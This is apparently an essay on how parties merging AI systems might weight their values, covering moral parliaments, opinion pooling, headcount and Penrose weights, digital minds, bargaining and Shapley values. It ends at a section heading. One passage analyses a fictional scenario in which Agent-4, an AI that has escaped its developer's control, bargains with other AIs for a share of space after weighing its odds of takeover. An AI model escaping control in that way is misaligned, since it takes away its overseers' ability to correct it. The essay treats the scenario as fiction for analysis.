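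This works because the choice about meat matters more to those delegates than most other choices do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish this from the claim that one theory's stakes are larger than another's, which requires a common scale. Seats and resource shares are designed to exclude comparisons of stakes between theories, and including them would remove the protection against fanaticism. In a merger, that protection seems to justify the exclusion, provided that the AI settles enough issues together for small parties to have something to trade.

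### Credences that vary with the decision

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should depend on the circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country can save either a stock of scarce insulin or one unconscious patient. The robot has too little computing power to predict reliably whether the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil reduce its credence in any evaluation that relies on such predictions.

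In one version, the robot starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 40% in a two-level theory, under which the robot follows a rule where there is one and calculates consequences otherwise. Both theories favour the insulin over the patient, by 1 to 0 under act utilitarianism and 4 to 3 under the two-level theory.

Both evaluations of the insulin depend on unreliable predictions, so the credences for that option stay at 60:40. For the patient, the two-level theory has a simple rule about saving lives, so the credences become about 13:87. The insulin scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, while the patient scores about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient, even though the insulin scores higher under both theories.

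This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an option to win if every theory prefers it. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods also violates the principle, but they don't consider this a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the total. For example, women can have higher admission rates than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall.

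It would surely be a fault in a merged AI to overrule A and B on something they agreed about, since they would have little reason to join an AI that could do so. The problem arises because the robot uses different weights for the two options. If it applied either set of weights to both, the insulin would win, by 2.2 to 1.2 or by 3.61 to 2.61. Parties could therefore let weights vary between decisions, as long as the same weights apply to every option within a decision. It also seems more natural to respond to a poor forecast by trusting the forecast less than by changing the credence in the moral theory.

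### Whose credence?

Philosophers designed the credence-based parliament, bargaining exponents and resource shares for a single decision-maker who is unsure which moral theory is right. In Lloyd's model, each owner is certain of its own theory, and the decision-maker's credences set the owners' shares. A merger has similar owners but no single decision-maker to supply the credences. A may be almost certain of its own view and B almost certain of the opposite one, and neither has any reason to accept the other's credences.

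The obvious remedy is to average the parties' credences. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), a handbook chapter, covers two ways to do this. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average, with or without weights. Geometric pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose A has 90% credence in its own view and 10% in B's, while B has 80% credence in its own view and 20% in A's. With equal weights, linear pooling gives A's view (0.9 + 0.2)/2, or 55%. Geometric pooling gives it $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.424$ and B's view $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.283$, which rescale to 60% and 40%.

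Now suppose that A exaggerates and B stays honest.

| Credence A reports in its own view | A's share, linear pooling | A's share, geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 55% | 60% |
| 99% | 59.5% | 83% |
| 99.9% | about 60% | 94% |
| 100% | 60% | 100% |

Under linear pooling, A can gain at most five percentage points. Under geometric pooling, a report of complete certainty removes B's view, and if both parties report certainty the result is undefined. An advantage of geometric pooling is that if a new argument changes both parties' odds by the same factor, they get the same result whether they update before or after averaging. Linear pooling lacks this property. But *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of these methods, evaluates them partly by the practical goals they might meet, and an important goal for a merger is to limit the reward for lying, which linear pooling does much better.

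Setting weights by credence still gives every party a reason to exaggerate its confidence. People can penalise an overconfident weather forecaster after the weather arrives, but no later event is likely to settle which moral view was correct. If every party claims certainty in its own view, linear pooling gives each view the weight of the party behind it. With equal weights, A and B get half each. The parties would then have to choose those weights on some other basis, such as population or bargaining power, and credence would no longer affect the result.

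C has the most to lose if A and B hide their doubts. Suppose the weights in the average follow population and C has 1% of the people. If A and B honestly report 30% credence in C's view and C is certain of it, the view gets 0.99 × 30% + 1%, or about 31% of the seats. If A and B deny having any doubts, it gets 1%. Credence weighting therefore helps C only if A and B admit their doubts even when doing so reduces their power. Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, warns of AIs whose objectives reflect only some people's values, and letting A and B hide their doubts would be an easy way to build one.

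### A working moral parliament

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* is a web program that divides a charitable budget among hypothetical projects. Users choose worldviews, each combining moral commitments with an attitude to risk, and assign delegates to them. The program scores every project under every worldview, and users choose how to combine the scores.

In one test, the organisation built a parliament to represent effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The choice of method changed the result dramatically:

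- My Favourite Theory favoured projects to prevent global catastrophes.
- Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and reducing risks from AI.
- Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare.
- Nash bargaining and a "moral marketplace", in which each worldview controls a share of the budget, spread the money most widely.

The parties to a merger could therefore agree on every credence and still disagree about nearly everything the AI should do.

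Factual estimates mattered too. One hypothetical project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. It did poorly at first, but with assumed benefits ten times larger, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, though approval voting did not. No delegate had changed sides, so a party that can't win extra seats by claiming high stakes could still gain a great deal by controlling the forecasts that all the delegates rely on.

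The seats in this test came roughly from a 2019 survey that asked people which moral view they identified with most, so they reflected how many people leaned towards each view rather than anyone's credence in it. Rethink Priorities also allows delegate numbers to represent how much weight different stakeholders should get. Szabo and Modgil likewise treat credences as a proxy for the share of people who support each theory. A merger would probably also end up weighting views by their number of supporters, because the parties can check a headcount but not a credence.

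## Setting weights by the number of people or minds represented

A headcount rule weights each party in proportion to the number of people it represents. Its usual justification is that people have equal moral standing, so nobody's wishes should count for more because of the party they belong to. Suppose B represents 1 billion people, A represents 100 million and C represents 10 million. B then gets 90.1% of the weight, A gets 9.0% and C gets 0.9%.

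### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the same principle to a superintelligence. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agree. The prediction includes everyone, and the AI's builders count no more than anyone else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, limits "everyone" to humans who currently exist.

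Yudkowsky thought programmers are ordinary people with no special claim to decide humanity's future. He also imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of getting its values wrong. Neither side would ever accept the other's values, but each could both give and follow the advice to include the whole world. Including everyone also gives people less reason to fight over the AI's starting values.

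That last reason matters most for a merger, but it will only persuade parties that fear losing such a fight. A may not be persuaded, because it could probably build an AI alone and would get only 9% of the weight under headcount.

A minority can prevail even when everyone has equal standing. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%, and preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. But he came to think that a large enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure, because a compromise rule is hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise. He admitted that a selfish 80% of humanity might disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to include a bill of rights, because its author would be imposing personal values on everyone. Instead, he suggested a "last judge" who could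 look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI, but couldn't change the outcome. C, with under 1% of the people, would have good reason to want more protection.

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for extrapolating only a subset of humankind. Yudkowsky had rejected a similar idea, giving more weight to wiser and kinder people. Somebody has to decide who is wise, and he thought that builders who chose the criteria would be taking over the world by proxy.

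### Equal people or equal parties

Weights can also give each party equal standing, as the US Senate does for states. A, B and C would then each get a third of the weight, and one person in C would count as much as 100 people in B. Weighting by headcount removes that inequality, but A and C could then never outvote B in a majority vote, even together. No weights can treat both people and parties equally unless the parties are the same size.

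Weights proportional to the square root of population fall between the two. They come from an argument about equality between people, which Lionel Penrose made in 1946. Suppose each bloc holds a referendum on every proposal, and its delegate casts all its votes for the winning side. Suppose also that each person is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of everyone else. One person's vote decides the referendum only if all the others split exactly in half. With three voters, the other two split evenly half the time. In a bloc of $n$ people, where $n$ is large and odd, the chance is

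$$\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

The chance of casting the deciding vote within one's own bloc is about 1 in 4,000 for a person in C, 1 in 12,500 in A and 1 in 40,000 in B. B has 100 times as many people as C, but each of them is only a tenth as likely to decide their bloc's vote. A person's chance of deciding what the merged AI does is their chance of deciding the bloc's vote multiplied by the chance that the bloc's vote is decisive. To give everyone the same influence, each bloc's voting power therefore has to be proportional to the square root of its population, and weighting blocs by headcount gives people in large blocs too much influence.

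For the three blocs, the square roots have the ratio 10 : 3.2 : 1, so B gets 70.6% of the weight, A 22.3% and C 7.1%. Voting power can differ from these weights. Under simple majority rule, B still wins every vote. If a proposal needs 75%, B needs the support of A or C, and the Banzhaf index gives B 60% of the power and the others 20% each. With only three parties, no threshold produces Penrose's proportions exactly.

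Square-root weights also reward groups for splitting. If B divided itself into ten blocs of 100 million, their combined share would be 88% instead of 71%. Under headcount weights, splitting would not change B's total share.

The assumption that people vote like tossed coins is also fragile. If each person in C had a 51% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie among 10 million people would be practically zero.

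### Weights that maximise total welfare

In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) looked for the weights that maximise the total expected utility of everyone in a union, instead of equalising power. If 62% of a country's people agree with their delegate's vote and 38% disagree, the surplus of supporters is 24% of the population. The best weight for a country is the expected size of this surplus.

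Their small example has two countries with one person each and a third with three people. Each person is equally likely to support either option, and gets 1 if the preferred option wins and −1 if it loses. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the largest country decides every vote, even when only two of its people support the winning option and the other three people oppose it. Its people often disagree, so its expected surplus, the average margin of its majority over its minority, is only 1.5. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, any two countries can outvote the third, which raises total expected utility from 1.5 to 1.75.

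To apply this to large populations, Barberà and Jackson divided each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members. People within a block always agree, and different blocks form their opinions independently. If all blocks have the same size, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights approach Penrose's square roots. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, and the best weights are proportional to population. This approach therefore supports headcount weights only if a billion people form no more independent blocks than ten million do.

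| Basis for the weights | B (1 billion) | A (100 million) | C (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per party | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Penrose's square roots | 70.6% | 22.3% | 7.1% |
| Barberà and Jackson, blocks of 1 million people | 70.8% | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Barberà and Jackson, with 40, 20 and 10 blocks | 86.2% | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Barberà and Jackson, same number of blocks | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
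| Headcount | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |

Barberà and Jackson compared their results with two sets of weights for the European Union's Council of Ministers. The first set came from the Nice Treaty of 2000. The best weights for blocks of 1 million people explained 96% of the variation in it, whereas population explained 81%. The second set, proposed by a constitutional convention in 2003, was proportional to population. The comparison shows what would have to be true to justify each set, not that either was efficient. Barberà and Jackson thought that reality was probably somewhere between these two conditions, since Malta surely contains more than one block but fewer than Germany.

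Under this approach, a delegate whose votes have nothing to do with what people at home want deserves little weight, however many people live there. If B were a dictatorship, its billion people would be a poor reason to give its government 90% of the weight in the AI. The threshold for passing a proposal is a separate choice from the weights. If people lose twice as much from a bad change as they gain from a good one, the best threshold is two thirds of the total weight. This threshold wouldn't help A and C if weights were set by headcount, because B could pass a proposal alone even at a threshold of 90%.

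Barberà and Jackson assumed that opinions in different countries are independent. If two countries usually agreed, the best rule might no longer be a simple weighted vote. Under these weights, people in larger countries can also expect better results than people in smaller ones when every country has the same number of blocks.

Both arguments for square-root weights depend on each bloc's delegates all voting the same way. A merged AI could avoid this by letting B's delegates split 52 to 48 when B's people do, or by learning from individuals directly. Weighting by headcount would then give each person the same influence.

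### Learning from individuals in proportion

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, tested a way to train an AI on individual preferences in proportion to how many people hold them. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a score to people's choices between pairs of answers. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, an AI that maximises this score always gives the first. So does an AI trained with Nash learning, a variant that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in such comparisons.

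Kim and colleagues wanted a method that satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving an answer up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the AI favours it too.
- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's probability is at least some guaranteed fraction of the share of people who rank it first.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group's share of the population limits how far it can raise its favourite answer by misreporting its preferences.

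Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer satisfies all four. But comparisons between pairs don't show how many people rank each answer first, so Kim and colleagues estimate an upper limit on that number. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to every rival, so the number who rank it first can't exceed the smallest number who prefer it to any single rival. The AI then gives each answer with a probability proportional to that limit.

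Suppose 50% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, 30% rank them Y, Z, X, and 20% rank them Z, Y, X. In head-to-head comparisons, the worst result is 50% for X, 50% for Y and 20% for Z. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become about 42% each for X and Y and 17% for Z. Y, which nobody ranks last, gets more than its 30% share of first choices.

If Z's supporters lie and put Y last, Y's limit drops to 30% and Z's probability rises to 20%, the highest they can push it. In general, a group with a share $w$ of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above $(w+1)/2$, so a group of 10% can't get more than 55%. In the worst case this is weak protection against small groups, though the limit is much tighter when few other people like the group's answer.

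In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the RLHF recommendation to a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the most proportional version of the new method. But RLHF scored 0 for proportionality, while the new method scored 0.49. A score of 1 would mean that every film was recommended at least as often as its share of first choices. When one group lied strategically, its favourite's probability rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. The gain was under 0.1 points with the new method at a setting that favoured majority choices somewhat more.

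The results for language models were much weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the colour preferences of 1,000 simulated people. The new method's best proportionality score was 0.09, so at least one colour came up less than a tenth as often as its support justified. A standard method, direct preference optimisation, scored 0. Another test used 52,000 general prompts, with comparisons supplied by GPT-4.1. The new method scored 0.50 against 0.38 when groups disagreed about style, but only 0.14 against 0.13 when they disagreed about the level of expertise.

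Some of the difficulty is mathematical. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ possible answers, no method that learns only from pairwise comparisons can guarantee a score above $2/M$ in every case. They also prove that no proportional method can always choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to represent many people's rankings with a few, and finds that some kinds of proportionality are always possible and others aren't. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists protecting minority values without making manipulation easier as an unsolved problem.

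A, B and C know their sizes, so they could skip the estimate, draw a person at random and follow that person's values. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses this as its main example of a rule that gives people no reason to lie. Random drawing suits an AI that answers millions of separate questions better than one that must make a single irreversible choice. Neither method protects the parties against a group that can increase its numbers.

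### Minds that can be copied

If digital minds count as people, the party with the most computing hardware can raise its weight by creating minds that share its values. A would need just over 910 million of them to outnumber B and C together. A rule that seemed to favour B would then favour A, because the weights would depend mostly on who owned the computers.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes this problem for democracies. Software is quick to copy, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries. If its members had equal political rights, they could become an enormous majority and take control of taxes, welfare and property law. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support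 a cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

Digital minds could become numerous enough to affect these weights fairly soon. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The paper counts systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, without assuming that they are conscious.

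It is unclear what to count. Shiller describes one model on one cluster of chips that provides the conversations of a hundred virtual friends, and counts a hundred minds because users would experience them that way, though counting models would give one. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) adds the complications of copies that merge their memories or lie dormant most of the time. *Artificial Persons* (2026) doubts that there is a clear answer for a system that can copy itself and merge with its copies at will. Each party to a merger would argue for the definition that gave it the most minds.

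Shulman and Bostrom look for remedies by asking what people would accept if anyone could clone themselves without limit. They expect that societies would prevent elections from being decided by who could afford the most clones. One option is to make people share their vote with their copies. If A's 100 million people made a billion copies, the resulting 1.1 billion minds would have one eleventh of a vote each, and A's total wouldn't change. This removes the reward for copying, and it seems the best of the remedies for a merger because nobody has to decide how many minds a system contains. But it gives a copy less say than an otherwise identical mind that nobody copied, and it doesn't cover newly designed minds.

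Another option is to restrict reproduction. Parents could be required to get a permit from a fixed quota, or to post a bond large enough to support their offspring. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting the political power of illegally copied minds. Enforcing these rules requires inspectors who can see what is running on privately owned computers, so A would have to let B and C inspect its data centres.

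The parties could instead fix the electorate at the start. Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive today and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to others, such as chimpanzees. This prevents anyone from manufacturing votes before the AI starts, but leaves newcomers dependent on people who would lose influence by admitting them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's, and argues that she would have a similar interest in taking part in decisions that affect her. Excluding her would then be wrongful disenfranchisement and would conflict with the equal standing that justifies weighting by headcount.

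Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise over resources that doesn't depend on votes. In their example, digital minds that benefit far more than humans from each unit of resources receive 99.99% of everything, and humans receive 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare would find this about 99.99% as good as giving those minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it over 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so much larger. However, something must stop the majority from taking the last 0.01% later. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, but they question whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's consent. A fixed share gives nobody a reason to make more copies, but the parties can't use headcount to decide its size.

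## Setting weights by contribution and bargaining power

Headcount weights may not persuade A, which has no reason to sign unless the merger offers it more than it could get without B and C. Bargaining power as a basis for the weights starts from that comparison, and the parties work out the weights in four steps:

1. Estimate what each party would get without a deal, which is the disagreement point.
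2. List the results the merged AI could achieve, and discard any that leave a party below its disagreement point.
3. Choose one of the remaining Pareto-optimal results, for example with the Nash rule.
4. Find the weights that would make a weighted sum choose the same result.

The weights come last, so they record a bargain that the parties have already struck.

### From the odds of winning to the weights

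In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most habitats disappear. The winner will impose its values on everything within reach. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so at even odds the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

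The two sets of values aren't exact opposites, so a deal is possible. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. They could also supply some robot or simulated animals that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would score this compromise at 60, so both would prefer it to the race.

In another case the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so the race is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Tomasik describes the frontier, the curve of Pareto-optimal deals, with an illustrative formula:

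$$u_E = 100 - \frac{u_W^2}{100}$$

where $u_E$ is the ecologists' score and $u_W$ is the welfarists'. With 80 and 20 as the disagreement point, the Nash rule with equal exponents gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33.

The slope of the curve gives the weights. At this point, the ecologists lose two thirds of a unit for each additional unit the welfarists gain. A weighted sum is highest there only if a unit for the welfarists counts two thirds as much as a unit for the ecologists, which means weights of 60 for the ecologists and 40 for the welfarists. The same formula covers even odds.

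| | Even odds | Ecologists have an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Scores without a deal (ecologists, welfarists) | 50, 50 | 80, 20 |
| Scores under the Nash rule | 63, 61 | 89, 33 |
| Weights that select this result | 45, 55 | 60, 40 |
| Ecologists' weights that both sides would accept | 41 to 50 | 53 to 71 |

The weights don't match the odds in either case. If the parties with odds of 80:20 used those odds as weights, the ecologists would score 98 and the welfarists 12.5. Racing is worth 20 to the welfarists, so they would do better to keep racing. This is a problem for the version of the value handshake in *The Hour I First Believed*, where the merged AI weights each goal by its side's odds of victory.

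Both sides can want a deal and still fail to reach one. Suppose the ecologists' AI insists that both sides gain equally, which would give the ecologists 90.6, while the welfarists' AI insists on the 33.3 it would get under the Nash rule. No point on the frontier satisfies both demands. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* raises this concern about AI systems that developers train separately, since they may learn incompatible rules for choosing among deals that benefit everyone.

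The odds are also hard to estimate. Tomasik takes them to be roughly proportional to each side's money, technology and political support, adjusted for how much it is likely to grow. A small movement that expects to grow should therefore refuse a low early offer, as startup founders might refuse to sell. But refusing can go wrong, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

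Each party also has a reason to exaggerate its strength. If A has a secret advantage, describing it might help B counter it. B could promise in advance to give A a larger share if an inspection confirms the advantage, but A would have to trust B to keep the promise once B knows the secret.

### When the frontier is straight

Sometimes no weights select the result the parties want. Tomasik considers an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, where both value resources linearly and the paperclip AI has twice as much power. Dividing the metal two thirds to one third seems natural, but no weights single out that split. Each unit of metal is worth as much to one AI as to the other, so the frontier is a straight line. Every division therefore gives the same total if the weights are equal, and the AI with the larger weight gets all the metal if they are not.

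One proposal is to bargain over the odds of a lottery that sets the weights. Paperclips would have a two-thirds chance of getting all the weight and staples a one-third chance. Each side can then expect as much as it would from a fight, without the damage. But the loser gets a weight of zero and so has a strong reason to demand a reweighting, which means both sides would have to give up their means of resistance before the draw. They could instead write the two-thirds to one-third split directly into the AI's instructions. Parties with linear utilities would value this as much as the lottery, and both would keep some weight.

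Bargaining strength can come from compatible goals as well as from power. Tomasik adds a staple design with room inside for paperclips, though the staple AI wouldn't bother to include them if it won a fight. Suppose that metal used for these filled staples also yields half as many paperclips as metal used only for paperclips. The Nash rule then gives staples half the metal, up from a third. The paperclip AI also gains, getting three quarters of the maximum number of paperclips instead of two thirds.

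Some agents would refuse any even split. Tomasik describes one that wants to build a single happy brain and values it by the square of its size. To this agent, a 50% chance of getting all the reachable matter is worth half the maximum, but a guaranteed half of the matter is worth only a quarter. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

### Deals made before the winner is clear

Parties with diminishing returns have much more room to bargain. In Forethought's model of the United States and China, utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, so winning 10,000 units is worth 4 and being left with 1 unit is worth 0. A side with probability $p$ of winning expects a utility of $4p$, the same as it would get from a guaranteed

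$$10^{4p} \text{ units}$$

At even odds this is $10^2$, or 100 units. A side accepts an equal split, which gives it 5,000 units, as long as $4p$ is at most $\log_{10} 5{,}000$, or about 3.7. Both sides therefore accept when one side's chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

Maximizing a weighted sum of logarithmic utilities gives each party a share of the resources equal to its weight, so the model also gives the range of weights that both sides would accept. In the table, the gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives what the contest is worth to it.

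| Stronger side's chance of winning | Weights for the stronger side that both would accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% to 99% | 9,800 units |
| 90% | 40% to 99.97% | 6,016 units |
| 95% | 63% to 99.98% | 3,688 units |
| 99% | 91% to 99.99% | 879 units |

The gain shrinks because the deal works like insurance. At even odds, each side risks losing nearly everything and will give up a lot to avoid that. A side with a 99% chance of winning faces little risk, so it demands almost as much as it would get by winning.

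Waiting to make a deal reduces the expected gain, even if news could bring the odds closer to even. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning today, and by next year its chance is equally likely to be 65% or 95%. The gain from a deal is 8,409 units today. Next year it will be either 9,577 or 3,688, which averages 6,632.

The stronger side may still prefer to wait. If the two countries always divided the gain equally, the United States would get 5,789 units today, but it values the gamble of waiting as much as a guaranteed 6,503. China values waiting at only 2,981. Together these amounts are less than the 10,000 units available, so China can offer 6,600 now and keep 3,400, which leaves both countries better off than waiting would. Forethought argues more generally that the weaker side can always offer the stronger side enough to make an early deal worthwhile.

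Strongly diminishing returns also make disagreements about the odds less dangerous. If both countries were 90% sure of winning, each would still settle for 3,981 units, so they could reach a deal. With linear utilities, each would demand about 9,000, and they would settle only if they expected fighting to cause very heavy losses.

### The price of fearing a war

A party that fears war can end up with much less than its strength suggests. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, three AIs divide space. Deep-2, a Chinese AI, gets 50%. Agent-4, an American AI that has escaped its developer's control, gets 25%. Elara-3, which acts for the United States and its allies, gets the other 25%.

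Deep-2 and Agent-4 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and they would probably lose an all-out war. Together they still get three quarters of space because Elara-3 dreads the death and destruction a war would cause. Elara-3 is also risk-averse, like the humans it represents, and would accept a smaller share rather than risk losing everything. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership, which is much more powerful than any government hosting Agent-4.

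The scenario is fiction, but Forethought's model offers a rough check on its reasoning. In that model, a side with a 90% chance of winning would demand at least 40% of the resources, so even strong risk aversion doesn't explain why Elara-3 accepts 25%. Much of the difference must come from its dread of war and from its keeping Earth, which the other two care little about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, an article on theories that derive morality from agreements between self-interested people, reports a similar worry that people may be exploited for their concern for others if that concern counts in the bargain. In a merger, a party could win a larger weight by convincing the others that it cares less than they do about the victims of a war.

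### Shares by contribution

Weighting by contribution, unlike weighting by bargaining power, credits a party only for what it adds to the merged AI, such as computing hardware, capital or data, and not for what it could destroy. Companies that merge often divide ownership this way. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the developer of Elara-3 absorbs a smaller AI company, whose shareholders receive 40% of the combined firm.

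Setting weights by how much each party spends is simple, but it ignores how the contributions work together. A's chips might be worth little without B's data, which might be worth nothing without the chips. The Shapley value, which Tomasik mentions as a way to divide the gains from a compromise, accounts for this. A party's Shapley value is the average value it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

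Suppose A alone could build an AI worth 40. It would be worth 90 with B's data, 50 with C's expertise, and 100 with both. B and C can't build anything without A.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 25 | 5 |

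A therefore gets 70% of the value, B gets 25% and C gets 5%. No party or pair could do better by leaving. For example, A and B together get 95 but could produce only 90 without C.

This stability disappears if B and C offer the same thing. Suppose A needs data from either one of them, and the AI is worth 100 with that data. The Shapley values are then 80, 10 and 10. A and B get only 90 together but could produce 100 without C, so they have a reason to leave C out. Tomasik notes that with more than two parties, a subgroup may break away even when every member prefers the deal to fighting alone.

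Two other problems make contribution hard to use. The Shapley value assumes that parties can transfer value to each other without loss, which suits dividing money or computing time better than weighting moral goals. The calculation also depends on what the AI would have been worth without each party, and nobody will build versions of the AI without them to find out. B would argue that its data was essential, and A would argue that it could have bought similar data elsewhere.

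### Threats, arming and parties without power

Setting weights by bargaining power rewards a party for the harm it can do. Suppose A has 100 units, and D, a newcomer that contributes nothing, has a weapon that would destroy half of them. Without a deal, A keeps 50 and D gets nothing. If both have linear utilities, the Nash rule equally divides the 50 units that a deal would save, so D gets 25. D's Shapley value, calculated from contributions alone, would be zero. The philosopher John Rawls had this sort of outcome in mind when he denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice.

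The prospect of such a bargain also gives the parties a reason to arm. Suppose A and B are equally strong and will divide 100 units in proportion to what each has spent on weapons. Each does best by spending 25, which leaves it 25 of the 50 units it receives. If they agree in advance to divide half of the units equally and only the other half by spending, each spends 12.5 and has 37.5 left.

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, prove a more general result. In their model, two parties dispute a piece of land, and each decides how much of its labour to use for making guns instead of goods. They know beforehand which rule will divide the land:

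- Split the surplus: each party gains the same amount over what it would expect from a fight.
- Equal sacrifice: each party gives up the same amount from the best result it could hope for.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule: each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

Identical parties each get half the land under all three rules, so neither gains land from its guns. They make the most guns when they split the surplus, because that rule responds most directly to threats, and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Both parties are therefore best off under equal sacrifice. In numerical tests with unequal parties, Anbarci and colleagues found that this ranking failed only when the differences between the parties were large.

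The Nash rule does badly by this standard too. According to *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, it always leads to some arming, whereas at least one of the other rules can support peace with no arms if the gains from trade are large. Before a merger, arming could mean stockpiling chips, sabotaging rivals' data centres or rushing out an unsafe AI to improve one's odds. The parties should therefore agree on a rule that responds weakly to threats before they start to arm.

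Parties with no power do worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that parties to this kind of contract must be able to contribute something, or at least threaten the arrangement. This could exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. C is in a similar position if it has nothing that A and B need. Tomasik points out that a powerful party's own values can count everyone equally, but C's people would then depend entirely on whether A or B cares about them.

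Tomasik regrets that compromises reflect power but sees no way around it, because a party that expects more from fighting will refuse the deal. An experiment by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) partly supports this. When players made their own demands, the bargains they reached reflected their unequal fighting strength, and conflict was more likely when the inequality was greater. When they instead considered a mediator's proposal, the balance of power did not affect the likelihood of conflict. A, B and C might therefore do better to vote on weights that an outsider proposes than to exchange demands.

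The philosopher David Gauthier proposed limiting the influence of threats by starting bargaining from what each party has gained without making anyone else worse off. D would then gain nothing from its weapon. In Forethought's model, neither country could count its chance of seizing nearly everything. Both would start from the 10 units they control today, and the Nash rule would give them equal weights whatever those chances were.

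A country with a 90% chance of winning would still accept those equal weights, since 5,000 units is more than the 3,981 the contest is worth to it. At 95%, the contest is worth 6,310 units, and the country would refuse. So the objection that a deal must reflect power rules out equal weights only when the odds are very lopsided or the gains from a deal are small. In Tomasik's case with odds of 80:20, the gains are smaller, and equal weights would fail because the ecologists won't accept a weight below 53.

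A deal that everyone signs may not last if one party could still win a fight, but a deal reached through threats isn't secure either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the contractarian argument that if parties may use violence to get an agreement, the threatened party is hardly better off than with no agreement. Such a party would probably try to change the weights as soon as it could.

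## Weights that shift with the accuracy of each party's predictions

However the parties set the first weights, they can also agree at the start on a formula for changing them. One such formula, from Critch and Russell's theorem about parties with different beliefs, moves weight towards the party whose predictions turn out to be more accurate.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

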